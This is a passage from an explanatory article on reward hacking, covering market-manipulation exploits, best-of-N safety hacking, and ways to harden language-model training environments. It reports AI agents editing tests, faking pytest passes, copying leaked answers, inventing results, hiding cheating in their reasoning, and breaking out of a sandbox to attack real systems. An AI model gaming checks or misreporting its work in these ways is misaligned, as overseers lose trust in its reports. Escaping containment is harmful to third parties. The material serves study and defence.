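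A designer who writes a complete list has effectively reconstructed the true reward. With a penalty of exactly 1, the robot's reward would have been the proxy minus the cost, which equals the number of units delivered. Few designers can write such a list for environments beyond a small grid.

### Passing a learned safety check

When designers cannot list the harms, they often train a safety model to recognise them. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies a system that samples $N$ responses from a language model, discards those that the safety model rejects, and returns the remaining one with the highest score from a learned reward model. *Safety hacking* occurs when the returned response is unsafe even though the safety model accepted it.

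A larger $N$ can make this more likely even if the safety model rarely errs. In a toy problem, each sample had a 39% chance of being safe and passing, a 1% chance of being unsafe and passing, and a 60% chance of being rejected. The unsafe samples that passed were worse on average, but the reward model's errors on them were five times as large. With one sample, about 2.3% of the returned responses were unsafe. With 8,192 samples, 99.96% were, because the reward model almost always overrated some unsafe response by enough to rank it first. Choosing at random among the accepted responses kept the unsafe rate near the one-sample level.

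Let $\Psi_A(t)$ be the chance that a single sample is safe, passes the check and scores above $t$, and let $\Psi_B(t)$ be the same chance for an unsafe one. Wachi and colleagues prove that safety hacking becomes certain as $N$ grows if the threshold $t$ can rise with $N$ in such a way that

$$N\,\Psi_A(t) \to 0 \quad\text{and}\quad N\,\Psi_B(t) \to \infty .$$

For example, if each sample has a 1% chance of being an unsafe response that the safety model accepts and that outscores every possible safe one, the system returns an unsafe response at least 63% of the time with 100 samples and 99% of the time with 500. A safety model that errs a hundred times less often doesn't prevent this, because the system can draw a hundred times as many samples.

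The effect was smaller with real language models and depended on the reward model. Wachi and colleagues collected 256 responses to each of 714 harmful prompts, filtered them with the safety model Llama Guard, and used a separate classifier to judge which were unsafe. When the reward model Beaver ranked the responses, the share of unsafe ones rose from 9.1% with one sample to 13.4% with 256. When the reward model Skywork ranked the same responses, the share fell to 6.8%.

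Wachi and colleagues also tested a selection rule that limits how strongly the system can favour any accepted response. The rule caps how far search can amplify the safety model's errors, but it can't remove them. With Skywork, 8.7% of the responses the rule returned were unsafe, compared with 6.8% when the system took the top-scoring response. The theory covers independent samples. An agent that learns from each attempt might find the safety model's errors faster, but Wachi and colleagues did not test this.

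### Charges and limits under uncertainty

Economists have long compared charges with limits as ways to control pollution. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Martin Weitzman showed that the two are equivalent when the planner knows all the costs and benefits. In that case, for any limit there is a charge that leads a profit-seeking firm to emit the same amount.

This equivalence assumes that each further unit of the activity is worth less to the firm than the one before, or costs it more. In the square-root market, however, the profit per share from manipulation grows with the size of the trade. The agent therefore does best by making either the largest trade allowed or none, whatever the charge per share, so only a limit can keep its trades moderate.

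For well-behaved activities, charges and limits differ once the designer is unsure what the activity is worth to the agent. A charge fixes the price and lets the amount vary, while a binding limit fixes the amount. Suppose the value to an agent of an extra share falls by $g$ dollars with each share it trades, and the harm from an extra share rises by $h$ dollars. If the uncertainty about the share's value has variance $\sigma^2$, Weitzman's formula for the advantage of the best charge over the best limit becomes

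$$\Delta = \frac{\sigma^2\,(g-h)}{2g^2}.$$

A charge is better than a limit if harm rises slowly, but worse if harm rises steeply. For example, suppose the first share is worth 8 or 12 dollars to the agent with equal probability, each further share is worth a dollar less than the one before, and shares are divisible. The net benefit in the table is the agent's gain minus the harm. It excludes the charge, which only transfers money.

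| Rise in harm with each share | Best charge | Shares traded | Average net benefit | Best limit | Average net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cents | $2 a share | 6 or 10 | $41.50 | 8 shares | $40.00 |
| 4 dollars | $8 a share | 0 or 4 | $4.00 | 2 shares | $10.00 |

When harm rises steeply, the charge produces either no trading or far too much. Weitzman thought planners who were unsure how steeply harm rises would often prefer limits, because limits are better at avoiding very bad mistakes. Charges gain an advantage when there are many independent agents, because those with the most to gain can trade more while the others cut back.

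A designer can also combine a charge with a limit. Weitzman (2018), in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*, notes that the best combination can't do worse than either alone, since a pure charge and a pure limit are both special cases of a combination. In the table's second row, combining a charge of 6.40 dollars a share with a limit of 2.4 shares raises the average net benefit from 10 dollars to 10.40.

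The right amount of exploitation is usually zero, and either a ban or a penalty larger than the agent's greatest possible gain would achieve that. But setting the penalty requires knowing that gain, which grows with the length of the task in the square-root market. A ban would not need to change with the task's length, provided that something can still detect and block the trade.

Weitzman's analysis gives a further reason to limit manipulation instead of charging for it. Limits gain an advantage over charges when the activity is worth most to the agent in the situations where it does the most harm. An agent that manipulates a market profits at other traders' expense, so a fixed charge deters it least when those traders stand to lose the most.

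## Testing whether an exploit remains

After changing an impact rule, a reward or a limit, a designer needs to know whether any exploit remains. A proof can cover every strategy in a model, while a search that finds nothing covers only the strategies it tried. If a search does find an exploit, that proves one remains, and anyone can check the result by adding up the cash.

An exhaustive search can prove whether an exploit remains. In the ten-step market, the agent has three choices at each of the first nine steps and must sell at the tenth, which makes 19,683 plans, few enough for a computer to try them all. But the result holds only for ten steps. If the agent may trade any fraction of a share, there are infinitely many plans, and a search can only sample them.

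Proofs have a different weakness, which is that they cover only the rule the designer wrote down. If the code fills orders at a slightly different price, the simulator may be exploitable even though the proof is correct. A designer with a proof still has reason to search the running code for exploits.

### A search procedure

1. Fix what counts as harm before looking at any results. In a market, this could be price manipulation, with the profit calculated from the cash that changes hands.
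2. Compute the best harmful strategy with the true rule. The builder of a simulator has the formula, so an optimiser can work on expected profit directly, starting from many different plans.
3. Train a learner that doesn't have the formula. It interacts with the code as it runs, so it may find mistakes that the formula leaves out.
4. Raise the search budget, with more starting points, longer training, shorter time steps and longer tasks. If the best profit keeps rising, the search isn't finished.
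5. Test the winning plans on fresh runs. A search keeps whatever did best, and some plans do well by luck. Among 1,000 plans that earn nothing on average, about 25 will look significantly profitable at the usual 5% level.

The learner needs a market that reacts to its trades. *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?* (Mizuta, 2020) used a genetic algorithm, which keeps the most profitable candidates and recombines and randomly alters them to make new ones. Each candidate was a list of 800 actions in a market with 900 simulated traders. After 15 million simulated runs, the winning list was to buy early, wait while trend-following traders pushed the price higher, and then sell. No manipulation emerged when the candidate's trades didn't affect prices, as in a backtest on historical data. A backtest that shows no manipulation is therefore no evidence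 that a trading agent won't manipulate a live market.

Mizuta ran the whole experiment once, using the same random numbers for every candidate, and did not test the winner on new ones. That was enough to show that manipulation can emerge, but part of the profit may have depended on that one sequence of random events.

A learner should also have to assemble the harmful strategy for itself. In *Learning Unfair Trading*, Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard (2015) supplied spoofing as a ready-made action in a small grid, where it moved an obstacle between the trader and a larger portfolio. Their agent could learn when to spoof, but the experiment couldn't show whether an agent would invent spoofing.

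Finally, the designer can check the search by running it on a market with a known exploit. If the search misses that exploit, finding none in other markets is weak evidence that none exist.

### A learner in an exploitable market

The 21-step market of Tsaknaki and colleagues can serve as such a check because its best two-speed plan has a known expected profit of about 0.00104. They asked whether a learner could find a profitable plan from limited data, and compared the learner with rivals that knew the form of the impact rule but had to estimate its parameters.

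The learner used deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a method for actions that can take any value in a range. One neural network, the actor, sets the size of each order based on the agent's holding, the step and the price. A second network, the critic, learns to predict the total future reward. Training shifts the actor towards orders with higher predicted reward, and random noise in the orders makes the agent explore. Training lasted 500 episodes of 21 steps each.

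The rivals estimated the impact rule from 500 or 5,000 simulated orders, each buying between 1 and 20 shares at a steady pace. An optimiser then computed the best plan for the estimated market. Tsaknaki and colleagues repeated both steps 100 times because the result depended heavily on the sample.

They used two plans computed from the true numbers as benchmarks: the best two-speed plan, and the best plan from a numerical search with 500 random starting points. They tested each method on 1,000 new runs at three levels of volatility, the standard deviation of the random price move at each step. The highest level, 0.0168, came from Microsoft's share price. The table gives average profits, with an asterisk on those significantly above zero at the 5% level. The figures for the fitted models are averages over the 100 repetitions, so they have no asterisks.

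| Method | Volatility 0.002 | Volatility 0.003 | Volatility 0.0168 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-speed plan, true numbers | 0.0013* | 0.0014 | 0.0032 |
| Numerical search, true numbers | 0.0023* | 0.0025 | 0.0048 |
| Learner, 500 episodes | 0.0005* | 0.0005* | 0.0011 |
| Model fitted on 5,000 orders | 0.0013 | 0.0001 | −0.4082 |
| Model fitted on 500 orders | −0.1071 | −0.2562 | −0.5942 |

The learner made a significant profit at volatilities of 0.003 and 0.002, but not at 0.0168, the only level based on market data. With the same amount of data, the learner did far better than the model fitted on 500 orders. That model's results varied widely, which suggests that it often traded in very large amounts. The optimiser treats its estimates as exact, so it places enormous orders when they understate the cost of trading.

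The comparison with 5,000 orders is closer. At 0.002, the fitted model earned more than twice as much as the learner. At 0.003, its profit differed significantly from zero in 5% of the repetitions, about the rate expected by chance if its true profit were zero.

Significance is also a poor measure of an exploit's size. At 0.003, the numerical search earned five times as much as the learner, yet only the learner's profit was significant. The learner held fewer shares, so random price moves affected its profits less. Their standard deviation was 0.0077, compared with 0.0501 for the numerical search.

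### What the training reward paid for

The reward in training was not the profit that the test measured. Buying $v$ shares at a price of $S$ changes the agent's cash by

$$-Sv - \kappa v^2,$$

where $\kappa v^2$ is the temporary cost. The reward that Tsaknaki and colleagues give for training is

$$Sv - \kappa v^2 .$$

The first term has the opposite sign, so the agent is paid the price of every share it buys. At the last step, the environment makes it sell whatever it holds. An agent that merely follows this reward will buy for twenty steps and then sell everything, which is the same pattern as a price manipulation.

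The paper's results support this reading. Tsaknaki and colleagues note that buying $S/(2\kappa)$ shares gives the highest reward for a single step. When they reversed the sign of the first term, the agent sold for twenty steps instead. The reversed reward matches the cash flow, and selling first can be just as profitable as buying first because impact is the same in both directions. But they report only the direction and size of those trades, and no test of whether they were profitable.

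Discounting adds to the problem because, with the paper's discount factor of 0.99, a reward at the last step counts for only 82% as much as the same reward at the first. An agent rewarded for buying therefore gains from buying early and selling late, and an agent rewarded for selling gains from selling early and buying late, even if its trades never move the price. Without discounting, and with the final sale included, the training reward would fall as the agent's profit from moving the price rose.

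The size of the orders is harder to explain. Under this market's profit formula, buying the same amount at each of twenty steps and then selling everything makes money if each purchase is below about 0.137 shares. If the agent bought the maximum of 15 shares at every step and the environment then sold all 300 at once, the agent would lose about 28. The reward favours the larger orders. At a share price of 1, the best single purchase would be about 1,667 shares, far above the limit.

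The agent evidently traded differently, because the spread of its test results matches purchases of about 0.048 shares a step. The formula gives a profit of about 0.00045 for purchases of that size, which is close to the measured 0.0005. The published reward doesn't explain such small orders, so the paper's description may not match its code.

A policy trained without the impact formula made money on fresh price paths by moving the price. But the reward and the forced sale can explain why it bought first and sold last, so the experiment doesn't show that the agent discovered manipulation by pursuing profit.

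A better test would use the true cash flow as the reward, without discounting, and let the agent decide when to close its position. It would also train the same learner in a market with linear impact. In that market, with the other numbers unchanged, the plan of buying 0.048 shares at each step would lose about 0.00024. If the agent still bought for twenty steps, the training setup would be the cause.

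### Noise hides an exploit without removing it

Volatility doesn't appear in the formula for expected profit, because the random price moves average out to zero whatever the agent holds. The best two-speed plan therefore has an expected profit of 0.00104 at all three volatility levels, but detecting it takes more runs when volatility is higher. Judging by the spread of the test results, the expected profit equals two standard errors after about 1,100 runs at a volatility of 0.002, 2,400 at 0.003 and 77,000 at 0.0168. The test used 1,000 runs, which was barely enough at the lowest level and far too few at the highest.

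An agent that trains for a million episodes has much more data than that, so a designer can't rely on noise for protection. The designer of a simulator can also switch the noise off, so that one run of the two-speed plan shows its exact profit. If the noise has to stay, the designer can run the plan on each random price path and on its mirror image, in which every random move has the opposite sign. For a plan fixed in advance, the noise cancels, and the average profit of the two runs is exactly the expected profit.

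Noise can also make an exploitable market look safe to somebody estimating its impact rule. With 500 orders at the highest volatility, Tsaknaki and colleagues estimated the exponent of permanent impact at 0.99, when the true value was 0.1. An exponent of 0.99 makes impact almost linear, so a designer who ignored the standard error of 1.88 might conclude there was almost nothing to exploit.

### Plans too complicated for a simple probe

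Even without noise, a search can fail because it tries only simple plans. Lee measures complexity in *blocks*, which are stretches of trading at one constant speed. The simplest round trip has two blocks, one for buying and one for selling.

When price impact follows the square root of trading speed and fades as the inverse square root of time, no two-block trading plan makes a profit. The market is still exploitable, but only by plans with at least three blocks, so a designer who checked only two-block plans would miss the exploit.

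Lee's plan of slow selling and 64 short bursts of buying has 129 blocks. The last 30% of the trading period is divided into 64 equal cells, and each burst fills the final sixteenth of a cell. The plan earns at least 0.109 in this market. Lee calculated this bound with interval arithmetic, which tracks guaranteed upper and lower limits through every operation, so rounding errors can't have created the profit. Similar plans with 513 blocks earn at least 0.174 when the size exponent is 0.6 instead of 0.5, and at least 0.044 when the decay exponent is 0.6. A profitable plan might need as few as three blocks.

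Each burst of buying in the 129-block plan lasts about 0.0003 of the period. A simulation with 100 equal steps can't represent such a burst because each step is 34 times as long. This is one reason to shorten the steps when raising the search budget. Some of the negative costs that Curato and colleagues found also appeared only with finer intervals.

Exploits may be harder to find when impact is almost linear. Lee proves that if the size exponent $\delta$ is close to 1 and impact fades with exponent $\gamma$, some profitable plan has at most

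$$C\,|\delta - 1|^{-2/(1-\gamma)}$$

blocks, where $C$ depends only on $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.5$, halving the distance from linearity multiplies this limit by 16. It is only an upper limit, so simpler plans may also work.

However, Lee shows that every exponent close enough to 1 is safe if the trader can use only a fixed number of blocks, each with a minimum duration. A simulator that lets the agent choose one speed per step imposes this kind of restriction. Its builder could correctly prove that the market is safe at the current step length, and someone could later make it exploitable just by shortening the steps.

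Simple probes can also lead a designer to set a penalty too low. When permanent impact grows as the square of the trading speed, a cubic charge with a coefficient of 0.0751 makes every two-block plan unprofitable over a period of length 1, but making every plan unprofitable requires a coefficient of about 0.088. At 0.0751, a trader can still make a small profit with four equally long blocks by buying at a speed of 0.9 and then selling at 0.25, 0.28 and 0.37.

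### When the simulator is wrong

All these methods test a simulator, while the agent may end up trading in a real market that responds differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* studies this gap. A *world model* is a set of predictions about how an environment responds to actions. Let $J_T(\pi)$ be the expected reward of policy $\pi$ when the environment follows model $T$. Two models $T$ and $T'$ are *exploitable* if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

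$$J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{T'}(\pi') > J_{T'}(\pi).$$

The models rank two policies in opposite orders. Skalse and colleagues' definition of hackable rewards has the same form, except that the reward changes and the environment stays fixed.

Two simulators differ in whether they apply a square root before or after fading, and the nine-share trade gains 8.73 dollars in one and loses 11.28 dollars in the other. If the builder tests the one where the trade loses money and the real market behaves like the other, the test will miss a manipulation that is profitable for the agent.

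As with hackable rewards, such disagreements are almost unavoidable. If the set of policies leaves room to shift every action probability slightly, any two models are exploitable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. Training an agent well doesn't avoid the problem, because the result also holds among policies close to the best. But the definition counts any reversal in ranking, however small, including one between two harmless policies.

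The paper therefore adds a tolerance. Two models are *$\varepsilon$-exploitable* if a different policy is better in each by more than $\varepsilon$. The two simulators above are $\varepsilon$-exploitable for any $\varepsilon$ below 8.73 dollars, since waiting earns nothing in either.

With a tolerance, it is possible to calculate a *safe horizon*. Suppose each step's reward lies between 0 and 1. Let $d$ be the model error, defined as the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any set of next states, after any action in any state. The effective horizon $h$ is 1 divided by 1 minus the discount factor, so a discount factor of 0.9 gives a horizon of 10 steps. The models are not $\varepsilon$-exploitable as long as $h$ is at most

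$$H(\varepsilon,d) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/d}}{2}.$$

With a tolerance of $\varepsilon = 1$ and a model error of $d = 1\%$, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Cutting the error to 0.1% extends it to only about 33 steps. A simpler but stricter rule is to keep the horizon below $\sqrt{\varepsilon/d}$.

These results assume finite numbers of states and actions, and their measure of error can exaggerate small differences between market models. If two deterministic models predict prices one cent apart, they always lead to different states. The error $d$ is therefore 1, and the safe horizon shrinks to $1+\varepsilon$ steps, even though one cent may hardly matter to a trader.

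The proof rests on a bound that is useful in its own right, which Sam Lobel and Ronald Parr established in 2024. It limits how much the value of any policy can differ between the two models:

$$B = h - \frac{h}{1+(h-1)d}.$$

This bound means that a policy may earn up to $B$ more or less in reality than in the simulator. If the best harmless policy earns over $2B$ more than any harmful one in the simulator, it therefore also earns more in reality. With an error of 1% and a horizon of 11 steps, $B$ is 1, so this guarantee requires a margin above 2 in the simulator. Huberman and Stanzl's test requires no margin, so even a simulator that provably passes it may approximate a market where manipulation is profitable.

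## Hardening the training environments of language model agents

Huberman and Stanzl derived exact conditions under which cheating is never optimal in markets. A designer can't do the same for a software project, because a language model agent working on one can run any command and create any file, and nobody can write a formula for the impact of all those actions. The designer can still ask whether any harmful policy gets more reward than the best harmless one, and change the environment wherever the answer is yes.

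In a typical coding environment, the agent gets a copy of a project, a description of a bug and access to a command line. It can read files, run programs and edit code until its time runs out. When it submits its work, a program called the grader runs a set of tests and gives a reward of 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise. The designer wants a working repair, but the reward depends only on the test results.

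Suppose a coding agent receives a reward of 1 when the tests pass. Honest work fixes the bug in 30% of attempts, while editing the tests so that they always pass succeeds in 95%, so the average reward is 0.30 for honest work and 0.95 for cheating. If the grader runs its own clean copy of the tests, editing the agent's copy earns nothing, and honest work earns 0.30 more than cheating. On a harder bug that honest work fixes in only 2% of attempts, this margin shrinks to 0.02. An exploit that the designer overlooked then earns more than honest work if it succeeds in more than 2% of attempts.

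### Common ways to cheat a grader

| Route | Example | Change that makes it worthless |
|---|---|---|
| Editing the tests | Replacing every check with a print statement | The grader runs its own copy, which the agent can't edit |
| Interfering with the test program | Ending the program with a success code before a failure registers | The grader calls the submitted code from a separate process and compares the output itself |
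| Finding a leaked answer | Installing a newer release that contains the fix | The designer blocks the network and deletes later versions, caches and build leftovers |
| Skipping the work | Inventing accuracy figures for a model that the agent never trained | The grader recomputes the figures on hidden data |

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two small language models on medium and hard programming problems and gave them permission to rewrite the tests, without prompting them to do so. A program that compiled earned 0.5 points, and passing all the tests earned 3 more. At first the models often rewrote the tests, but they inserted checks that their own programs failed. After about ten training steps they mostly tried to solve the problems, with little success. From about step 25 they went back to rewriting the tests, this time replacing the checks with print statements,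 and cheating became their main strategy. On easier problems, one of the models kept working honestly. Wu and Tang made the tests editable to study this behaviour, and they acknowledge that restricting permissions is generally simpler than the training method they propose.

An agent whose code runs inside the test program can fake a passing result even when the test files are protected. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, studied three ways to do this with pytest, a common Python testing tool. A submission can end the program early with a success code, return an object that Python treats as equal to everything, or include a configuration file that makes pytest report failures as passes. Their stricter grader blocks all three by calling the submitted function in a separate process and comparing its output, as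 text, with the right answer. It still accepts answers hard-coded for the test cases, so a grader also needs inputs that the agent has never seen.

Leaked answers are a problem because many coding tasks come from real projects whose bugs somebody has already fixed. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on the Chinese company's language models, describes an agent that had to fix a bug in an old version of pytest. The agent installed a newer version and read the repaired code.

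An agent may also skip the work and invent its results. One task in the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* requires an agent to build a machine learning model in five steps and report how well it performs. The submission checker verified only that the report contained the right kinds of numbers and that a model file existed. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained mainly by reinforcement learning, made up plausible numbers and submitted an empty model file.

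### Measuring the effect of simple repairs

The benchmark measures how often agents cheat when an honest solution is available. Its four main families of tasks involve building data pipelines, tracing faults through log files, speeding up programs and reconstructing datasets from scattered files. Each family has six steps, which agents can face separately or in a chain where later steps depend on earlier results.

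Software logs every command and file access and sorts exploits into six categories: reading leaked information, tampering with the evaluation, faking or skipping steps, exploiting a weak output checker, tailoring answers to visible tests, and disrupting the grader. Success and cheating are recorded separately, because an agent can submit a correct answer that it copied. In one run, OpenAI's o3 found a file containing the answers and copied them in two tool calls, while doing the task honestly takes about eight.

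The study covered 13 models, all released before 2026. The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3 has the same architecture and initial training as R1-Zero but learned mostly from examples afterwards, and it used an exploit in 0.6% of runs. Reinforcement learning may not account for the whole gap, because the two models differ in all of their later training.

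In the baseline environment, grading scripts and task metadata sit where the agent can read them, much as test files do in the public benchmark SWE-bench. The study then tried four repairs, first one at a time and then together:

| Change to the environment | Runs with an exploit |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Random file names or codes that must carry through the steps | 5.2% |
| Checks that each step really took place | 4.4% |
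| No access to files that the task doesn't need | 4.1% |
| Grader outside the agent's workspace, with strict format checks | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

Together, the repairs cut the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of 87.7%. Task success was 83.2% before the repairs and 82.8% after, a difference chance could easily explain. If each repair had stopped its share of exploits independently of the others, about 1.3% of runs would still have contained an exploit. The actual figure was lower, which suggests the repairs mostly block different exploits.

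These rates include only exploits that the logging rules can recognise. A manual check of 50 unflagged runs found no missed exploits, but with a sample that small, about 6% of unflagged runs could still contain one, which is roughly as high as the baseline exploit rate.

The benchmark also has harder versions of its tasks, with more data, more decoys and tighter limits but the same opportunities to cheat. A successful honest solution took a median of 23 tool calls, up from 12. All 13 models cheated more often on the harder versions, with the rate rising from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3, from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 0% to 1.2% for Claude Opus 4.5. The increases for the two Claude models are too small to be significant individually, but a rise in all 13 models is very unlikely to be chance. The absence of cheating on easy tasks is therefore only weak evidence that a model won't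 cheat on hard ones.

Cheating also rose sharply once chains reached five steps. In every family, the fifth step is the first that the grader checks against data hidden from the agent, so the agent can't confirm that its honest work has succeeded.

### Searching until no exploit turns up

Xiaomi prepared the training environments for MiMo-V2.6 in rounds. For coding tasks, it blocked network access, deleted every project version later than the one the agent had to repair, and removed files that might reveal the solution. A separate language model agent, the "hack agent", then searched the environments for ways to earn the reward without doing the task, using examples from earlier training runs as a guide but also looking for new exploits. Xiaomi fixed the exploits it found and ran the hack agent again.

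The hack agent found many exploits that Xiaomi had not seen in training, and repeated searches kept exposing more. Xiaomi stopped when the hack agent could no longer find a working exploit in any environment.

Meeting this stopping rule is good evidence that the routes already found no longer work and that one particular searcher can't find others. It doesn't prove that no others exist, and the agent in training may search much harder than the hack agent did. If a single attempt finds a certain exploit one time in 20, a hack agent that makes one attempt misses it 95% of the time. But Xiaomi's training makes 16 attempts at each task in a batch, so there is a 56% chance that at least one of them finds the exploit. Training would then reinforce that attempt and make the exploit more common in later batches.

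Xiaomi detected cheating after the search had ended. It audited the agents' work throughout training, and on many of the coding tasks another model set the reward to zero when it confirmed that an agent had used a leaked answer. Confirmed cases stayed below 2% of attempts, and 2% of the roughly 25,000 attempts in each training step is about 500. The true share could be higher because the audits may have missed some cases. The low rate may also not be due entirely to the environments, since Xiaomi had earlier trained the models on examples of cheating followed by corrected reasoning.

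A search also achieves little if nobody acts on what it finds. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company froze changes to its training environments for about a month from April 2026. It flagged over 10% of the environments for problems such as exploitable rewards and broken tasks, and put them back into use only after repairing them. Anthropic also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed warnings from its automated monitors as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer.

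To test how such flaws affect a model's behavior, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments it knew were exploitable. In simulated tests, the model tended to break out of its sandbox, the isolated system meant to contain it, and attack other systems. It had not misbehaved as much before this training. Anthropic also counts impossible tasks as flaws, because an agent can earn the reward only by cheating. It asks outside testers to confirm that every task has a solution.

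### The safety gridworlds, rebuilt for language models

AI Safety Gridworlds (2017) is a set of small grid games for testing reinforcement learning agents. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned nine games into text and gave them to four language models without explaining the goals or rewards. In five of the games, the reward differs from a hidden score that measures what the designer wants.

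In one game, the agent can take a shortcut through a hazard. The penalty for doing so is deducted from its reward only when a supervisor is present, but is always deducted from a hidden score. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 points of reward but 13.4 on the hidden score. It took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was present, so it may not have understood the hazard.

Another game rewards a boat for entering arrow tiles on a circular track, to encourage it to complete laps. GPT-5-mini instead entered a single tile, stepped back and entered it again, over and over. Penalizing backward moves would remove the gain, as with the bicycle agent's circles.

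An agent can also get a high hidden score by accident. In a game about accepting interruption, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored close to the maximum because it mistook the interruption tile for an item to collect and walked into it.

Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, directly on the reward. The reward rose, but the hidden score did not improve and sometimes fell. The models were already competent enough to find a rewarding routine early, and they settled on it before discovering the safe policy. Larger models, prompts that encouraged exploration and more precise credit for individual actions did not change what the reward measured, and they did not solve the problem.

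### Training that gives no credit for a set-up

Many exploits need preparation. An agent that writes very easy tests gets no extra reward for writing them, but it is rewarded later when its program passes them. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the earlier action with the later reward, just as it credits the nine purchases in the ten-step market with the profit from the final sale.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove this credit. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Training adjusts each action $a_i$ in state $s_i$ to maximise only

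$$r^I(s_i,a_i) + r^A(s_i,a_i),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer may think far ahead, but must not base the judgement on what the action actually led to.

In the square-root market, buying the first share costs 101 dollars. An overseer who sees no reason to own the share gives no approval, so the agent waits. The reward for buying doesn't include the profit from a later sale, and the overseer doesn't need to know that manipulation is possible. An honest investor's agent would buy a share only if the approval were worth more than the share's price.

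Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to control the current state, the immediate reward and the approval, but no later state or reward. The agent can therefore still gain by misleading the overseer about a single action. They tested the method in three settings:

- **Writing tests.** A language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, not on how much they covered. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests and poor programs that passed them. With MONA it earned less reward, but its programs did better on a separate set of good tests.
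- **Loan decisions.** A model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided from the rewritten text. In this artificial data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so 70% of the time. The ordinarily trained model learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summary, which the monitor missed. The MONA model did about as well as possible without using nationality.
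- **Blocking a camera.** An agent on a grid earned 1 point for each box it pushed into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it saw a box go in. By blocking the camera first, the agent could push in both boxes. Each step cost 0.01 points, so the second box was worth up to 100 extra steps. The ordinarily trained agent blocked the camera, and the MONA agent pushed in one box.

In the camera setting, cheating returned when the training horizon was long enough. In the square-root market, no round trip of six steps or fewer makes money, so training could safely use a six-step horizon. But in most environments, nobody knows the length of the shortest exploit.

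Cheating also returned in the loan setting when approval depended on outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model make a decision from each summary and used the result as the approval. The model in training again learned to signal nationality.

MONA also can't stop exploits that take a single step, such as hard-coding the expected answers into a program, and it prevents the agent from learning good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. For instance, it would probably not have led the Go program AlphaGo to play the 37th move of its second game against Lee Sedol, a move that looked like a blunder to top players. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend it for current systems, and present it as preparation for much more capable ones.

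*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced the ideal overseer in the camera setting with one learned from examples. In the original team's published data, ordinary training led to cheating in 91.5% of episodes, while MONA with ideal approval led to no cheating and the agent behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath's best learned overseer also led to no cheating, but the agent behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, so the agent may not have learned enough to cheat.

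### Changing the agent instead

Telling an agent not to cheat is the simplest intervention, but it delayed and reduced cheating without preventing it when Hu and colleagues trained four models with the exploitable pytest grader. Their system prompts ranged from requesting cheating to forbidding it. The models' written reasoning often hid the cheating or disguised it as legitimate.

Stating the goal only partly helped in the boat game. Telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps raised its average hidden score from −9.1 to 22.0, out of a maximum of about 45. Qwen3-235B-Thinking averaged 48.4 without any instruction.

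Whether an agent cheats can also depend on what it has recently seen. Hu and colleagues showed other models ten submissions from an agent that had learned to cheat. Claude Opus 4.7 then cheated in 84.9% of its own submissions, while GPT-5.5 did so in 0.4%. The stricter grader would have given neither model any credit for copying these exploits.

*Gradient routing* controls which parts of a model learn from which attempts. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested it on arithmetic puzzles where Qwen3-8B submitted both an answer and the function that tests it. The model could cheat by replacing the test, removing one of its rules or switching to an easier puzzle. A monitor detected only replaced tests. Without intervention, the model replaced the test in most attempts. When the researchers penalised flagged attempts, the model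 stopped replacing tests but removed a rule in about 26% of attempts.

For gradient routing, Ward and colleagues added two sets of new parameters to the model. When the monitor flagged an attempt, training on it changed only one set, which the researchers switched off after training. The monitor never affected the reward, so the model gained nothing by evading it. With both sets active, the model replaced the test in up to 38% of attempts. With that one set switched off, cheating of every kind fell almost to zero, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training. When every attempt changed both sets, switching one off still left cheating in about 22% of attempts.

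The kinds of cheating that the monitor missed never became common under gradient routing, probably because the model could keep earning the reward by replacing the test. The method might work less well if a model discovered one of these first.

Ward and colleagues could easily have fixed the flaw in these puzzles by having the grader run its own test function. They left it in place to represent tasks where nobody can measure true performance during training. A designer may have no clean test to substitute in such tasks, but routing requires only a monitor that catches some of the cheating.

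### A boundary that did not exist

In four cybersecurity tests that Anthropic assessed in September 2026, the prompts stated that the Claude models had no internet access. A misconfiguration had left the connection open, and the models broke into real systems. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software, and 15 systems installed it. Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify that their systems are isolated before every evaluation, and to tell the model not to use the internet instead of telling it that it can't.
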